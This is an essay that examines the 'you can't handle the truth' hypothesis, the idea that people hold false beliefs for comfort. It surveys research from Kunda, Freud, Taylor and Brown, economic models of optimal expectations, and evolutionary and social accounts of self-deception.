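# The "you can't handle the truth" model of motivated reasoning and the evidence against it

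## What the hypothesis says

Philosophers and psychologists have long tried to explain why people keep pleasant beliefs despite evidence against them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), a mother named Allison believes that her daughter has no learning difficulties, although most of what Allison has seen suggests otherwise. She wants her daughter to be doing well and fears that she isn't, so she misreads the signs, which leaves her calmer than an honest look would.

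One explanation of why Allison and many other people hold false beliefs is that these beliefs protect their wellbeing, which the truth would harm. This is called the "you can't handle the truth" model, or the comfort hypothesis. Its defenders apply it well beyond worried parents. People tend to think themselves better than average at many things, supposedly because a realistic view would be hard to bear, and religious believers expect to meet their dead again, supposedly because grief would otherwise be too much. Many people use the idea without thinking of it as a theory. According to *The Truth About Denial*, a book on bias in science, politics and religion, to say that someone is "in denial" is to say that a situation threatens them emotionally and that they have misjudged the evidence as a result.

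### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), by the social psychologist Ziva Kunda, is the starting point for most later work on how wishes affect beliefs. Kunda counted as a motive any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Psychologists now mostly use "motivated reasoning" to mean reasoning guided by a directional goal.

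Kunda thought wanting to believe something affects what people remember. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university recalls her successes more readily than her failures. She may also come up with a theory about why her type of personality suits academic work. She knows of evidence against her belief, but it doesn't come to mind, so she feels objective. In one experiment that Kunda reviewed, Rasyid Sanitioso, Kunda and Geoffrey Fong led some people to think introversion was desirable and others to think extraversion was, then asked them for memories related to the trait. People led to value introversion recalled more introverted memories and were more likely to recall one first.

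Kunda suggested that a wish might only prompt a question, such as "Is my date nice?", and that ordinary habits of thought then produce the bias, because people checking an idea tend to look for instances that fit it. When Sanitioso asked people whether they were extraverted, they remembered more extraverted things about themselves than people he asked about introversion, and this difference didn't require them to wish for either answer. If Kunda is right, Allison's hope for her daughter could bias her just by leading her to ask "Is she doing fine?"

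People reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that seems reasonable, one that they think would persuade "a dispassionate observer". In the introversion experiments, natural extraverts and natural introverts both shifted their view of themselves towards the trait they had learned to admire, but the extraverts still saw themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did. Other researchers found that, after watching a taped conversation, people liked the person they expected to date better than the alternatives. Allen Omoto and Eugene Borgida found no such effect among white men who expected to date a white woman and knew little about her beyond her tastes in food and colours. Kunda argued that those men had nothing to build a case from. The case need not be a good one, though. The Southern Star, an Irish newspaper, retells Kunda's story about her mother,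 a heavy smoker, who dismissed an article on the dangers of smoking in pregnancy by pointing to her tall sons.

This limit also partly answers an objection that the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez raised against accounts of self-deception that don't involve an intention to deceive oneself. People often badly want something to be true yet believe it is false, so these accounts need to explain why a wish biases people only some of the time. On Kunda's view, it does so when the evidence leaves room for the desired belief. David Dunning and colleagues found that people were more likely to rate themselves above average on vague traits, such as sensitivity, than on clearly defined ones, and that this tendency shrank when the researchers supplied a definition. One would expect these results if people were seeking comfort, but also if any other wish were biasing them.

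Other wishes can also affect reasoning. William Klein and Kunda showed people a student with a perfect score in a history trivia game. Those who expected to be his partner rated his knowledge higher than those who expected to play against him. In a study by Zvi Ginossar and Yaacov Trope, people judging a hit-and-run accident normally ignored how common green cabs were in the city, but took it into account when asked to answer as the green cab company's lawyer. The case was imaginary, so the verdict probably didn't affect anyone's peace of mind. Both results are good evidence that goals affect reasoning, but we can't learn much from them about whether people need protection from the truth.

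Popular definitions of motivated reasoning often don't separate the phenomenon from the comfort hypothesis, which is meant to explain it. The Astral Codex Ten post *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* defines motivated reasoning as the tendency to believe "comfortable lies", such as that one's wife isn't having an affair. This definition makes the comfort hypothesis true of every case before anyone has checked the evidence.

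Kunda's 1987 caffeine study comes closer to showing that people reason to comfort themselves. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who drank little, but only when it described the risks as serious. Among men, whom Kunda presumed to hold the same prior opinions about caffeine, consumption made no such difference. The women with the most to fear may have doubted the article in order to feel less afraid, but a woman who wanted to keep drinking coffee with a clear conscience might have doubted it too.

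### From anxiety to self-esteem

Almost a century before Kunda's review, Sigmund Freud made painful ideas central to his account of mental illness. In *The Defence Neuro-Psychoses* (1894), he described patients who had been well until they met an idea they could not bear, and who remembered trying to "push the thing out". One was a governess who had fallen in love with her employer and resolved not to think of it because she found it incompatible with her pride. Freud thought such efforts never quite worked, because although the idea lost its force, the feeling attached to it reappeared as a bodily symptom or an obsession.

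Freud's most extreme case was a girl who was sure that a young man returned her love, though he was visiting the house for another reason. On the day of a family festival she waited for him until the last train had come and gone, then hallucinated his voice in the garden and ran down in her night-dress to meet him. For two months she lived "in a happy dream" in which he was always beside her. In Freud's explanation, a false belief replaced an unbearable truth and brought relief, as the comfort hypothesis says. The case is thin evidence, because he arrived at this explanation ten years afterwards, with the help of hypnosis, and he admitted that he had analysed very few psychoses of the kind.

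Freud and his daughter Anna went on to describe a set of defence mechanisms, largely unconscious ways of keeping painful thoughts at bay. People repress memories, deny their faults or project them onto others, and find respectable reasons for bad behaviour. The Freuds thought these defences served to reduce anxiety and other mental pain. In the middle of the twentieth century, the psychoanalyst Otto Fenichel reinterpreted their purpose as protecting self-esteem, and later psychologists followed him. Simler and Hanson (2018) tell this history in *Self-Deception*, a chapter of their book *The Elephant in the Brain*, and label the whole tradition the "Old School". They sum it up as the idea that people deceive themselves because they "can't handle the truth", echoing Jack Nicholson's line in the 1992 film *A Few Good Men*. They don't accept this idea, mainly because they doubt that evolution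 would have protected people's feelings in such a harmful way.

Fenichel's change alters which false beliefs the hypothesis predicts. If false beliefs reduce anxiety, they should mostly concern danger, illness and death, but if they support self-esteem, they should mostly concern one's own talents and character. On the self-esteem version, a man's flattering opinion of his driving becomes a central case, even though it does nothing obvious to reduce his fear of dying. Simler and Hanson's illustrations of the Old School include both kinds, a person who would rather not know that he may have cancer and a person who would rather not know that he will probably lose a competition.

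Psychologists have since added more threats to the list, including uncertainty and the awareness of death, and more ways of coping, such as strengthening close relationships or seeing the world as meaningful. Hart (2014) surveyed these theories of "psychological defense" and complained that results were contradictory and that too many theories made nearly the same predictions. This should worry defenders of the comfort hypothesis, because with enough threats to choose from, almost any belief can be explained as protection against one of them. The hypothesis is only worth testing if its defenders say beforehand which truth would hurt and which belief is supposed to help.

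### Three claims that sound alike

The comfort hypothesis is that people hold some false beliefs because those beliefs feel good or improve their wellbeing over time. People who argue for it tend to move between this claim and two others, that some false beliefs feel good and that some improve wellbeing over time.

Some false beliefs feel good, but people may not hold them for that reason. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sam mishears the weather forecast and tells Joan that tomorrow will be sunny. Suppose that Joan has planned a picnic. Her false belief pleases her, but she holds it because of what Sam told her, and she would also have believed him if he had said it would rain.

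The claim that false beliefs are good for people in the long run is more substantial, and the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown made a well-known argument for it in 1988. It still doesn't settle why people have the beliefs, because a benefit explains a belief only if it helps to produce the belief or keep it in place. Someone might think too well of herself because her parents praised everything she did, and be happier for it, though the happiness played no part in how she formed the opinion. The philosopher Van Leeuwen notes that when Taylor calls such illusions "adaptive", she means that they are useful in life or good for mental health, not that natural selection produced them.

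Conversely, a belief can comfort someone now and leave them much worse off later. Freud's girl got relief from her belief, but she was psychotic. Kunda allowed that illusions may help people as long as they don't act on them, but noted that people who play down the early symptoms of skin cancer may die of it. So evidence that a belief harms people over time doesn't refute (c) if the belief soothes them now.

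Philosophers disagree about whether self-deception requires an intention, but the comfort hypothesis can do without one. Astral Codex Ten speculates that comfort could keep a belief in place because people learn to repeat what turns out better than they expected and to stop doing what turns out worse. Eyesight would be dangerous if it worked this way, since anyone who learned not to recognise lions because seeing them is unpleasant would soon be eaten. But opening a budgeting program when you suspect you are behind on your taxes is an action, and dread can teach you not to do it. On this account, Allison can keep her belief by putting off the call to her daughter's teacher, without lying to herself.

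A direct test of (c) is to remove the distress and see whether the belief goes too. The closest tests in Kunda's review come from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when, for instance, they have freely argued for something they reject. They usually then shift somewhat towards the position they argued for. In Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith's classic experiment, people who had described a boring task as a lot of fun rated it 1.35 on average on a scale from −5 to 5, while people who hadn't praised it rated it about −0.45. Joel Cooper, Mark Zanna and Peter Taves later gave people a tranquilliser before an experiment of this type, and the shift in attitude disappeared. Claude Steele and Thomas Liu found that it also disappeared when people had some other way to feel good about themselves.

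This is the right sort of evidence because it ties the change of mind to the bad feeling, but the changes are small. Students who had endorsed a law limiting free speech were less opposed to it than other students, but they still opposed it. Results from a passing embarrassment in a laboratory also may not carry over to lifelong convictions about God or one's own talents.

### A strong version and a weak one

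Defenders of the hypothesis don't always make clear how much they mean it to explain. They could mean that the desire for comfort is the main source of biased belief (the strong version) or that it is one source among several (the weak version). The tranquilliser experiment nearly establishes the weak version by itself, and fear surely does sometimes keep people from recognizing something obvious.

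The strong version requires much more, namely that most of the beliefs people hold against the evidence spare them some pain. A single unwelcome belief, meaning a weakly supported belief that distresses its holder, doesn't refute it. A jealous man who is miserably certain of an affair that never happened may just be unusual. But if there are very many like him, or if most pleasant errors have some cause other than avoiding pain, the strong version fails and the weak one is unaffected.

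One can also hold the strong version about one subject and the weak version about another, for example that consolation is the main reason for religious belief but a minor influence on politics. Most people who find the model convincing probably hold a mixed view like this. The evidence therefore has to be judged subject by subject, and a good result about coffee drinkers doesn't show that the model explains religious belief.

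## The case that false beliefs protect wellbeing

For much of the twentieth century, most psychologists who wrote about mental health thought that healthy people see themselves and the world accurately. Marie Jahoda, who surveyed their theories in 1958, thought a healthy person could take in unwelcome facts without distorting them. Taylor and Brown (1988) argued instead, in *Illusion and Well-Being*, that healthy people typically think too well of themselves, exaggerate their control over events and expect too bright a future. They called these errors positive illusions and thought they help people be happy, care for others and work well. The article is one of the most cited in social psychology, according to Replication Index, a blog that criticises it.

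### Taylor and Brown's three illusions

Taylor and Brown needed a way to tell when people's opinions of themselves were too high. In some experiments, the researchers had decided who would succeed or fail at a task, so they could compare the assigned results with what people remembered. Qualities such as likeability can't be measured exactly, so for these Taylor and Brown took it as a sign of illusion if most people rated themselves above most other people.

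Much of the research they reviewed fitted this pattern. People thought good traits described them better than the average person, and bad traits less well. When Peter Lewinsohn and colleagues had observers watch students in a group task, the students rated themselves as friendlier, warmer and more assertive than the observers rated them. People felt they had more control over dice when they threw them themselves. They thought they were more likely than their peers to enjoy their first job or have a gifted child, and less likely to have a car accident or become ill.

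People who were moderately depressed or had low self-esteem tended to lack these illusions. They remembered good and bad information about themselves equally well, and their opinions of themselves were closer to observers' opinions of them. Taylor and Brown thought most of the evidence suggested that depressed people are more accurate, but didn't claim that they always are.

To argue that illusions are good for people, Taylor and Brown (1988) needed a standard of mental health that didn't already include accuracy, since otherwise illusions would be unhealthy by definition. They took the usual criteria, removed accurate perception and kept three others: happiness, the ability to care for others, and the capacity for productive, creative work.

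Happy people tend to have more of the illusions, but Taylor and Brown admitted that this evidence was "largely correlational", so happiness might cause the illusions. They also cited some experiments. Cathy McFarland and Michael Ross had people succeed or fail at a laboratory task and led them to attribute the result either to themselves or to the task. People felt better after a success if they credited themselves, and less bad after a failure if they blamed the task. This is good evidence that a flattering explanation can improve someone's mood for a while, but it doesn't show that such explanations lead to lasting mental health.

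The argument about caring for others is weaker. It depends mostly on the idea that illusions make people cheerful, and on earlier findings that cheerful people were more willing to help others and start conversations.

Taylor and Brown argued that people who expect to succeed try harder and for longer, so they sometimes succeed where a realist would have given up. Carol Diener and Carol Dweck compared children who felt in control of a task with children who felt helpless, including cases where both did equally well. After a failure, the children who felt in control looked for ways around it and hardly seemed to notice that they had failed. Taylor and Brown concluded that believing an illusion can help make it true, but acknowledged that it can also keep someone working on a problem that has no solution.

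Taylor and Brown came closest to the comfort hypothesis when they wrote about threat. They cited evidence that people flatter themselves more when something threatens their self-image and when the matter is important to them. Many women with breast cancer believed that they could personally stop the cancer from coming back, even when it was likely to return, and those who believed this had adjusted better to their illness. Taylor and Brown also cited Ernest Becker, who argued in *The Denial of Death* that people need illusions to cope with the terror of living in a dangerous world.

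Taylor and Brown proposed that experience doesn't correct people's common illusions because several things filter out or soften bad news about oneself. Friends and colleagues mostly keep criticism to themselves or put it politely. People look for information that fits what they already think, remember it better, and doubt the competence or motives of anyone who contradicts it. When a failure shakes someone's confidence, the effect may fade with time. People may also admit to being very bad at one or two things, such as tennis or managing money, and then avoid them.

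Most of these filters don't depend on a need for comfort. Taylor and Brown noted that a woman who thinks of herself as shy may look for signs that she is shy. Looking for confirmation flatters most people only because they already think well of themselves. If illusions last this way, someone with an unfairly low opinion of herself should keep it just as easily. Taylor and Brown therefore made a much fuller case that illusions help people than that people have illusions because they help. They made a related point in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited* (1994), after the psychologists Randall Colvin and Jack Block criticised their article. They replied that their critics had mistaken evidence on how common illusions are for evidence that illusions promote wellbeing.

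### Freud on religion

Sixty years earlier, Freud (1928), in *The Future of an Illusion*, had traced religion to a need for comfort. He thought that people first feel helpless as small children, when they rely on their fathers. When they grow up and find that they are still helpless before earthquakes, disease and death, they imagine a much more powerful father. In his account, the gods take the terror out of nature, reconcile people to fate, especially death, and make up for the suffering people cause each other. A believer can think that someone kind is watching over her, that she will live on after she dies and that the wicked will get what they deserve.

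Freud used "illusion" to mean a belief that someone holds largely because of a wish, whether or not it is true. A poor girl who expects a prince to come and marry her has an illusion, even though princes have occasionally married poor girls. This definition concerns what causes a belief, so Freud was defending the comfort hypothesis itself, whereas Taylor and Brown mostly defended the claim that illusions do people good. His main argument was that the doctrines of religion are "all just as we should wish it ourselves", and that our ignorant ancestors were unlikely to have solved the riddles of the universe in such a convenient way. That is a reason to suspect that a wish caused these beliefs, but it isn't proof, because people can believe something welcome for ordinary reasons, as Joan did when Sam told her it would be sunny.

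Freud's own account also has a difficulty. He wrote that individuals don't invent religious ideas but receive them ready-made, as they receive the multiplication table. If a child believes in heaven because her parents do, we don't need a wish to explain her belief. The wish would have to explain why people first came up with the idea of heaven, or why they find the belief so hard to give up.

Freud also didn't think that people need religion. He doubted that they had been happier in the centuries when everyone believed, and he thought that someone brought up without religion might manage perfectly well. He compared its consolations to a sleeping draught. A man who has taken one every night for decades can't sleep without it, but other people can. In Freud's view, many believers couldn't handle the truth, partly because of how their parents had raised them.

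### Why economists allow for comforting beliefs

Economists have usually assumed that information can't hurt, because someone who receives bad news can use it to make better choices or ignore it if it is no use. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, object that this leaves out how beliefs feel. A man who expects to go bankrupt next year is miserable this year. Anticipatory utility is the pleasure or dread people feel now because of what they expect later, and once economists allow for it, a false belief can be worth having.

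George Akerlof and William Dickens built an early model in 1982 in which false beliefs protect wellbeing. According to FEE's essay *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996), the workers in their model first accept dangerous jobs for the higher wages. They then come to believe that the work is safer than it is, because being afraid every day is unpleasant, and as a result they may not buy safety equipment they need. The workers foresee all this when they choose the job. Bryan Caplan, an economist and former student of Dickens, described them on Econlib as fully rational people who deliberately choose to be irrational.

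In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) removed the deliberate choice of beliefs. In their model, people's beliefs settle, without their knowledge, at whatever level makes them happiest on average over their lives. People enjoy expecting good things, but they also act on what they expect. A woman who enjoys believing that she will be rich will also save less carefully than if she expected to be poor. So the happiest belief balances the pleasure of hope against the harm from bad decisions.

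Brunnermeier and Parker showed that a little optimism typically increases wellbeing. Suppose a woman is saving the best amount for her old age. If optimism leads her to save very slightly less, she loses almost nothing, because near the best amount the advantages and disadvantages of saving a little less nearly cancel out. But the pleasure she gets from expecting a comfortable old age grows in proportion to how much she exaggerates it. Economists call the gain first-order and the loss second-order. Halving a small error halves the pleasure but cuts the loss to about a quarter, so when the error is small enough, the pleasure is larger than the loss.

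This could explain why people buy lottery tickets, which lose money on average but let the buyer dream of a fortune. People in the model can misjudge how likely something is but can't believe in something impossible, so someone without a ticket can't believe that she will win.

One of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples shows that a belief can be comforting even if it sounds pessimistic. They imagined a market for an investment with a 75% chance of doing well. In their solution, every investor misjudges that chance. The 78% who buy believe it is 82%, and the other 22% believe it is only 38% and bet against the investment. Those who bet against it expect their bets to pay off, so their belief is as comforting to them as the buyers' belief is to the buyers.

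Simler and Hanson doubted that evolution would have protected people's feelings by making their beliefs less accurate. Brunnermeier and Parker considered a similar objection, that realists would drive optimists to extinction. They replied that people who become less optimistic when mistakes would do more harm are hard to exploit, that many economic settings favour those who take more risks, and that happiness is linked to better health. These arguments make it plausible that optimists could survive, but they aren't evidence that people evolved to be optimistic because it felt good.

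Bénabou and Tirole accept that people distort the truth for comfort, but add that they also do so because some false beliefs are useful. They compare this to a parent who tells a child that crime never pays and homework always does. A person with poor self-control may benefit from telling herself something similar, because she will then work harder. Religion, which they call the "number one form of valued beliefs", usually provides both comfort and self-discipline.

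Defenders of useful illusions disagree about whether a false belief can help by changing behaviour or only by feeling good. In Brunnermeier and Parker's main model, any change in behaviour that a false belief causes is a loss, and hope is valuable only because it feels good. For Taylor and Brown, the change in behaviour is one of the main benefits. The difference matters because a useful belief can be unpleasant. Bénabou and Tirole describe a successful student who tells herself that her past exams were easy so that she will study hard for the next one. She underrates herself, and this probably worries her. If defenders of the comfort hypothesis counted her as evidence for it, the hypothesis would be compatible with almost any belief, pleasant or not.

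People can't believe something just by wanting to, so Bénabou and Tirole also list ways they might come to believe it. They can avoid finding out, play down bad news, or do things that they can later treat as evidence about themselves, as when a sick man forces himself to do something strenuous to prove that he is fine. They can also misremember. Soo Hong Chew and colleagues gave people four questions from an IQ test. Two months later, they showed them the same questions, along with two new ones and all the answers, and paid them to recall accurately how they had done. Misremembering a wrong answer as right was six times as likely as misremembering a right answer as wrong. For the questions they had never seen, 56% remembered answering correctly and 9% remembered answering incorrectly. Some of these errors may have a simpler cause, since a question looks easy once the answer is next to it.

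### A simplified model

The trade-off between hope and bad decisions is easier to follow in a simplified model, which leaves out most of Brunnermeier and Parker's mathematics. Let p be the true chance of something good, such as passing an exam, and let q be the chance that a person believes she has. Hope gives her a pleasure of a·q, where a stands for how much she enjoys expecting the good outcome. Acting on a false belief costs her c(q − p)², where c stands for how much mistakes matter. Her payoff is:

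a·q − c(q − p)²

Squaring the error makes the penalty very small for small errors and large for large ones. Brunnermeier and Parker derived this pattern from people's choices, whereas here it is just an assumption.

As q rises, pleasure grows at a constant rate a, while the cost grows at a rate of 2c(q − p), which gets larger as the belief moves further from the truth. The best belief is the one at which these two rates are equal:

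q* = p + a/(2c)

Suppose her true chance is 0.6, with a = 0.2 and c = 0.5. If she believes the truth, her payoff is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If she raises her belief to 0.61, she gains 0.002 in pleasure and loses only 0.00005 from the error, which is forty times less. Her best belief is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, which gives her 0.16 in pleasure minus 0.02 for the error. Her payoff is then 0.14, which is 0.02 more than if she believed the truth. If errors do half as much harm (c = 0.25), her best belief rises to 1.0. She is then certain she will pass an exam she has a 40% chance of failing, and her payoff is 0.04 higher than if she believed the truth.

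| Belief (truth = 0.6) | Extra pleasure | Net gain if c = 0.5 | Net gain if c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.0175 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.015 | 0.0375 |
| 1.0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.04 |

When c is 0.5, the net gain rises with the size of the error and then falls back to zero. Some psychologists describe positive illusions the same way. Chen (2025), in *Adaptive value of positive illusions*, argues that moderate illusions help people and extreme ones harm them, and that the best level depends on how much stress people face and how resilient they are. This is reasonable but hard to refute, because a defender who hasn't said beforehand where moderation ends can call any harmful illusion extreme.

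The simplified model goes wrong when mistakes have no consequences. People should then be completely certain of whatever they would most enjoy believing, but almost nobody is. Brunnermeier and Parker recognised that beliefs may be unable to stray far from reality even when errors are harmless, and suggested adding a penalty for large distortions. Kunda's finding that people need a reasonable case for what they want to believe is one reason to think such a penalty exists.

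### Six predictions

If people hold false beliefs for comfort, we would expect the following. Some of these predictions come directly from the model, and others need extra assumptions.

1. Biased beliefs are pleasant. This follows directly, because as long as people enjoy hope at all, the best belief is always rosier than the truth. It doesn't follow that everyone feels good. A patient who has a one in ten chance of recovery and thinks it is three in ten is still frightened, but her mistake comforts her. What the model rules out is a belief that is grimmer than the evidence, such as the jealous man's certainty about an affair that never happened. One has to judge this from the believer's own position, as with the investors who bet against the market. One also has to assume that people distort the truth for comfort and not to motivate themselves, because the student who underrates herself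 would otherwise be an exception.

2. Bias grows as errors get cheaper. This is also a direct consequence, since the size of the error is a/(2c) and halving c doubles it. Brunnermeier and Parker cite research in which people gave more optimistic probabilities when nothing depended on their answers, and they note that weather forecasters and people who publish gambling odds are very accurate.

If this is right, and if mistakes about politics and cosmology do the individual almost no harm, bias should be greatest in those subjects. The assumption about harm looks safe for cosmology, since someone can be wrong about how the universe began without suffering for it. It's less safe for politics. One vote hardly ever decides an election, so a voter loses little by misunderstanding trade policy, but Bénabou and Tirole point out that his convictions also affect what other people think of him and what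 he thinks of himself. The subject also has to offer some comfort. Most people would get little pleasure from believing that the universe is a billion years older than it is, however harmless the mistake, so the bias should be largest on questions such as whether there is a life after death.

3. Bias grows under threat. Taylor and Brown said so, but it doesn't follow from the model without a further assumption. Bad news lowers p, and the best belief falls by the same amount. If the woman's chance of passing drops from 0.6 to 0.4, her best belief drops from 0.8 to 0.6, and she is still wrong by 0.2. A threat usually also makes mistakes more expensive. Someone who finds a lump has more to be afraid of than usual, but she also has more to lose by ignoring it, and if a and c both double, her error doesn't change. For the prediction to hold, the comfort of a false belief has to grow faster than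 its cost. This is likely when nothing can be done, as with an incurable illness, and much less likely when seeing a doctor early would save her life.

4. Bias works in private. Nobody else appears in the formula, so people should be just as biased about things that they will never discuss with anyone. Taylor and Brown cite a review by Anthony Greenwald and Steven Breckler, who found that people rate themselves at least as favourably in private as in public. A defender of the weak version of the hypothesis can accept that people also exaggerate to impress others. On the strong version, most of the bias should still be there when nobody is listening.

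5. Losing the belief hurts. In the first example, a woman who learns that her chance is 0.6 and not 0.8 immediately loses 0.04 in pleasure. She gets 0.02 back through better decisions, probably some time later. The immediate loss follows from the model, but it is weak evidence for the comfort hypothesis, because people are sorry to lose any pleasant belief, including one that they picked up by accident. Joan would be disappointed to hear that it was going to rain on her picnic.

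Lasting harm from learning the truth would be better evidence, but predicting it requires assuming that people don't get used to the truth or find some other consolation. Freud's comparison of religion to a sleeping draught suggests that believers who lose their faith should suffer more than people who never had any. Bénabou and Tirole note that people often become angry when someone challenges their religion, morality or politics, whereas a person who only wanted to be right would welcome the information. But people might be just as angry at an insult to their group, so anger alone doesn't show that they need the belief for comfort.

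6. People avoid frightening information. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal illness, decline a free and accurate test for it, and Bénabou and Tirole see this as an attempt to avoid distress. Surprisingly, the simplified model alone gives the opposite result. Suppose that the woman's true chance is either 0.5 or 0.7, that both are equally likely, and that a free test would tell her which it is. If she can go on exaggerating after she sees the result, she should take the test, because she can then exaggerate by exactly the right amount. Her average payoff is 0.14 with the test and 0.135 without it.

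If the result is too clear to reinterpret, however, she is better off not knowing, because she has to believe exactly what the test shows and her average payoff falls to 0.12. Explaining information avoidance therefore requires assuming that people can interpret vague evidence in their favor but can't do much about a clear result. Kunda's work makes this assumption plausible. If it is right, people should be most reluctant to take the most accurate tests.

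## Rival explanations of biased belief

All six predictions assume that people give up accurate information to feel better. In *Self-Deception*, Simler and Hanson doubt that evolution would have produced minds that do this, because there are simpler ways to feel better that don't require false beliefs. If painful facts damage self-esteem, natural selection could have made self-esteem sturdier. If people suffer too much anxiety, they could have evolved to feel less of it when facing the same danger.

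They compare comforting self-deception to heating a cold house by blowing hot air on the thermostat, which raises the reading but leaves you shivering. They also imagine a general whose army is surrounded, with mountains blocking its escape. Erasing the mountains from his map might be a relief, but they would still be there, and he would plan his retreat badly. A general with an accurate map would soon beat him.

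### Could comforting beliefs have evolved?

In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett looked for false beliefs that had themselves helped people to survive or have children. It wasn't enough for a belief to make people happy, because natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, even if it makes people miserable. They found the evidence inconclusive for delusions, belief in gods who punish wrongdoers, and self-deception that helps people fool others. The only candidates left were positive illusions.

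Some of their evidence concerns health. In the late 1980s, Reed and colleagues followed gay men who had learned about a year earlier that they had AIDS. Men who scored high on a measure of realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than men who scored low, even after the researchers controlled for age, time since diagnosis, number of symptoms and how healthy the men said they were. If refusing to accept death kept the low scorers alive longer, a comforting belief protected them. But the study was observational, so something the researchers didn't measure could have made some men both more willing to accept death and likely to die sooner.

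McKay and Dennett's other main evidence concerns love. In a study by Wenger and Fowers, 86% of parents thought their own children had more good qualities than the average child. McKay and Dennett suggest that such illusions help parents to keep caring for their children. If so, the illusions could well have evolved, but they mainly benefit the child, and they could do so even if the comfort hypothesis is wrong and parents could bear the truth.

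McKay and Dennett also speculated about something much closer to the comfort hypothesis. Boat engines have a cheap metal pin that breaks when the propeller hits a log, which protects the more expensive parts. They suggested that whatever normally keeps wishes from controlling people's beliefs might give way in a similar manner under extreme stress. They describe B.X., a musician who lost the use of his arms and legs in a car accident. His partner cut off all contact and began another relationship, but he became convinced that she was still faithful to him. Butler, who reported the case, thought this delusion kept him from being overwhelmed by depression. B.X. is a very good example of a man who couldn't handle the truth, but he also had severe head injuries, which may have caused the delusion by themselves.

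McKay and Dennett wrote before Simler and Hanson, but their paper suggests an answer to the thermostat comparison. Evolution modifies whatever is already there and can't always reach the simplest solution. Turning down anxiety might be harmful, since a person who felt less of it might also be slower to run from a lion. But they admit nobody can say whether it's easier for a mind to misinform itself or to keep accurate information and react to it differently until we know more about how the brain does either.

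Wilson and Lynn (2010) were more sceptical. They thought useful false beliefs were common but positive illusions were a weak example of them. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, in *It is likely misbelief never has a function* (2010), questioned whether even positive illusions have a function. She pointed out that errors can be both common and useful without being common because they are useful. Taylor and Brown's argument does not show that usefulness explains why positive illusions are common.

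Even if Simler and Hanson are right that the mind did not evolve to comfort itself, people might still believe things for comfort. People didn't evolve to drink diet cola, but they drink it because it tastes sweet, and a soothing belief could attract them in much the same way. Simler and Hanson's objection is a good argument against the claim that evolution gave people false beliefs to protect their fragile feelings, but it doesn't rule out that a particular widow believes in heaven because the belief soothes her.

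Simler and Hanson come close to saying this themselves. They accept that people who distort information about their health feel as if they are protecting themselves from distress. They think threats to the ego hurt because our ancestors needed other people to think well of them. If that's right, someone could avoid a painful truth purely to escape the pain, even though the pain evolved for social reasons.

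The comparison with the general also works best for beliefs that people act on. If he erases mountains on the far side of the world from his map, his army will be fine. Simler and Hanson themselves think that false beliefs do limited harm, because the parts of the brain that guide action can hold on to the truth while the conscious mind believes something else. Their account depends on this, since otherwise lying to yourself to impress others would be as dangerous as redrawing the map.

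A defender of the comfort hypothesis can also argue that different parts of the brain hold different beliefs. But if the truth stays in the parts that produce fear, believing something else may not bring much comfort. Simler and Hanson describe a fervent believer in heaven who still fears death because the oldest parts of her brain have no concept of an afterlife.

### Beliefs that impress other people

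On the social account, people hold biased beliefs because of how others respond to them. Trivers, in *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*, could see almost no reason for a solitary animal to misrepresent the world to itself. An animal that deceives others has a reason, because liars give themselves away through signs such as a changed voice or sweaty palms, and a person who believes her own story doesn't show them. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, add that lying takes mental effort, that people who discover a deception may be more forgiving if the deceiver believed it, and that unjustified confidence has many social advantages.

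Trivers used himself as an example. He had been stealing pens, lighters and chalk from people for at least forty years without noticing at the time, and had once walked off with all of a school principal's keys. He thought his ignorance helped him because he could be sincerely surprised if anyone challenged him. It didn't always help, since he also pocketed his own chalk while lecturing and then had nothing to write with.

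Simler and Hanson take the argument further with an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by pulling off his steering wheel and waving it, but only if his opponent sees it. Simler and Hanson conclude that it's never useful to have a false belief that you keep entirely to yourself. Trivers, however, thought that a hopeful attitude to the future might be useful in itself, even to animals that don't live in groups.

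Kevin Simler's essay *Crony Beliefs* gives the strongest version of the social account. He imagines a building company in a corrupt town that hires the mayor's incompetent nephew and keeps him on to please the mayor. Simler thinks many of our beliefs are like the nephew. They describe the world badly, but we keep them because other people reward us for having them. He tentatively proposes that social rewards are the root cause of all our biggest thinking errors.

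He imagines a species called *Solo sapiens*, as intelligent as ours but with no social life. He thinks its members would make only small, random mistakes that they could easily correct. The social account differs here from the comfort hypothesis. Members of this species would still get sick and die, and know it, so if people believe in an afterlife because death is too frightening, *Solo sapiens* should believe in one too.

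The social account has an advantage in explaining unwelcome beliefs. In a Chinese parable that Simler and Hanson retell, a powerful official brings a deer to the emperor's court and calls it a horse. He later murders everyone who wouldn't agree. Agreeing showed loyalty because the claim was absurd. People can show loyalty just as easily by believing something frightening, such as that most of humanity is going to hell. A believer may lose sleep over this and still gain more from her church's trust than she would from a calmer view.

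It's hard to show that a given belief has social causes. Simler suggests some signs: the belief doesn't affect any practical decision, the believer is too confident but doesn't want to bet on it, criticism makes him angry, and he wants to advertise the belief. Comfort would explain all but the last just as well, since people should also protect a soothing belief from criticism, and being wrong would matter less when nothing depended on it. Comfort doesn't require an audience, though. Simler concedes in *Evidence for epistemic cronyism* that it's nearly impossible to prove that any single belief has social causes. He also thinks people posture to so many different audiences that outsiders can't work out which one a belief is for. The comfort hypothesis has the same problem, because it lists so many threats that outsiders can't work out which one a belief protects against.

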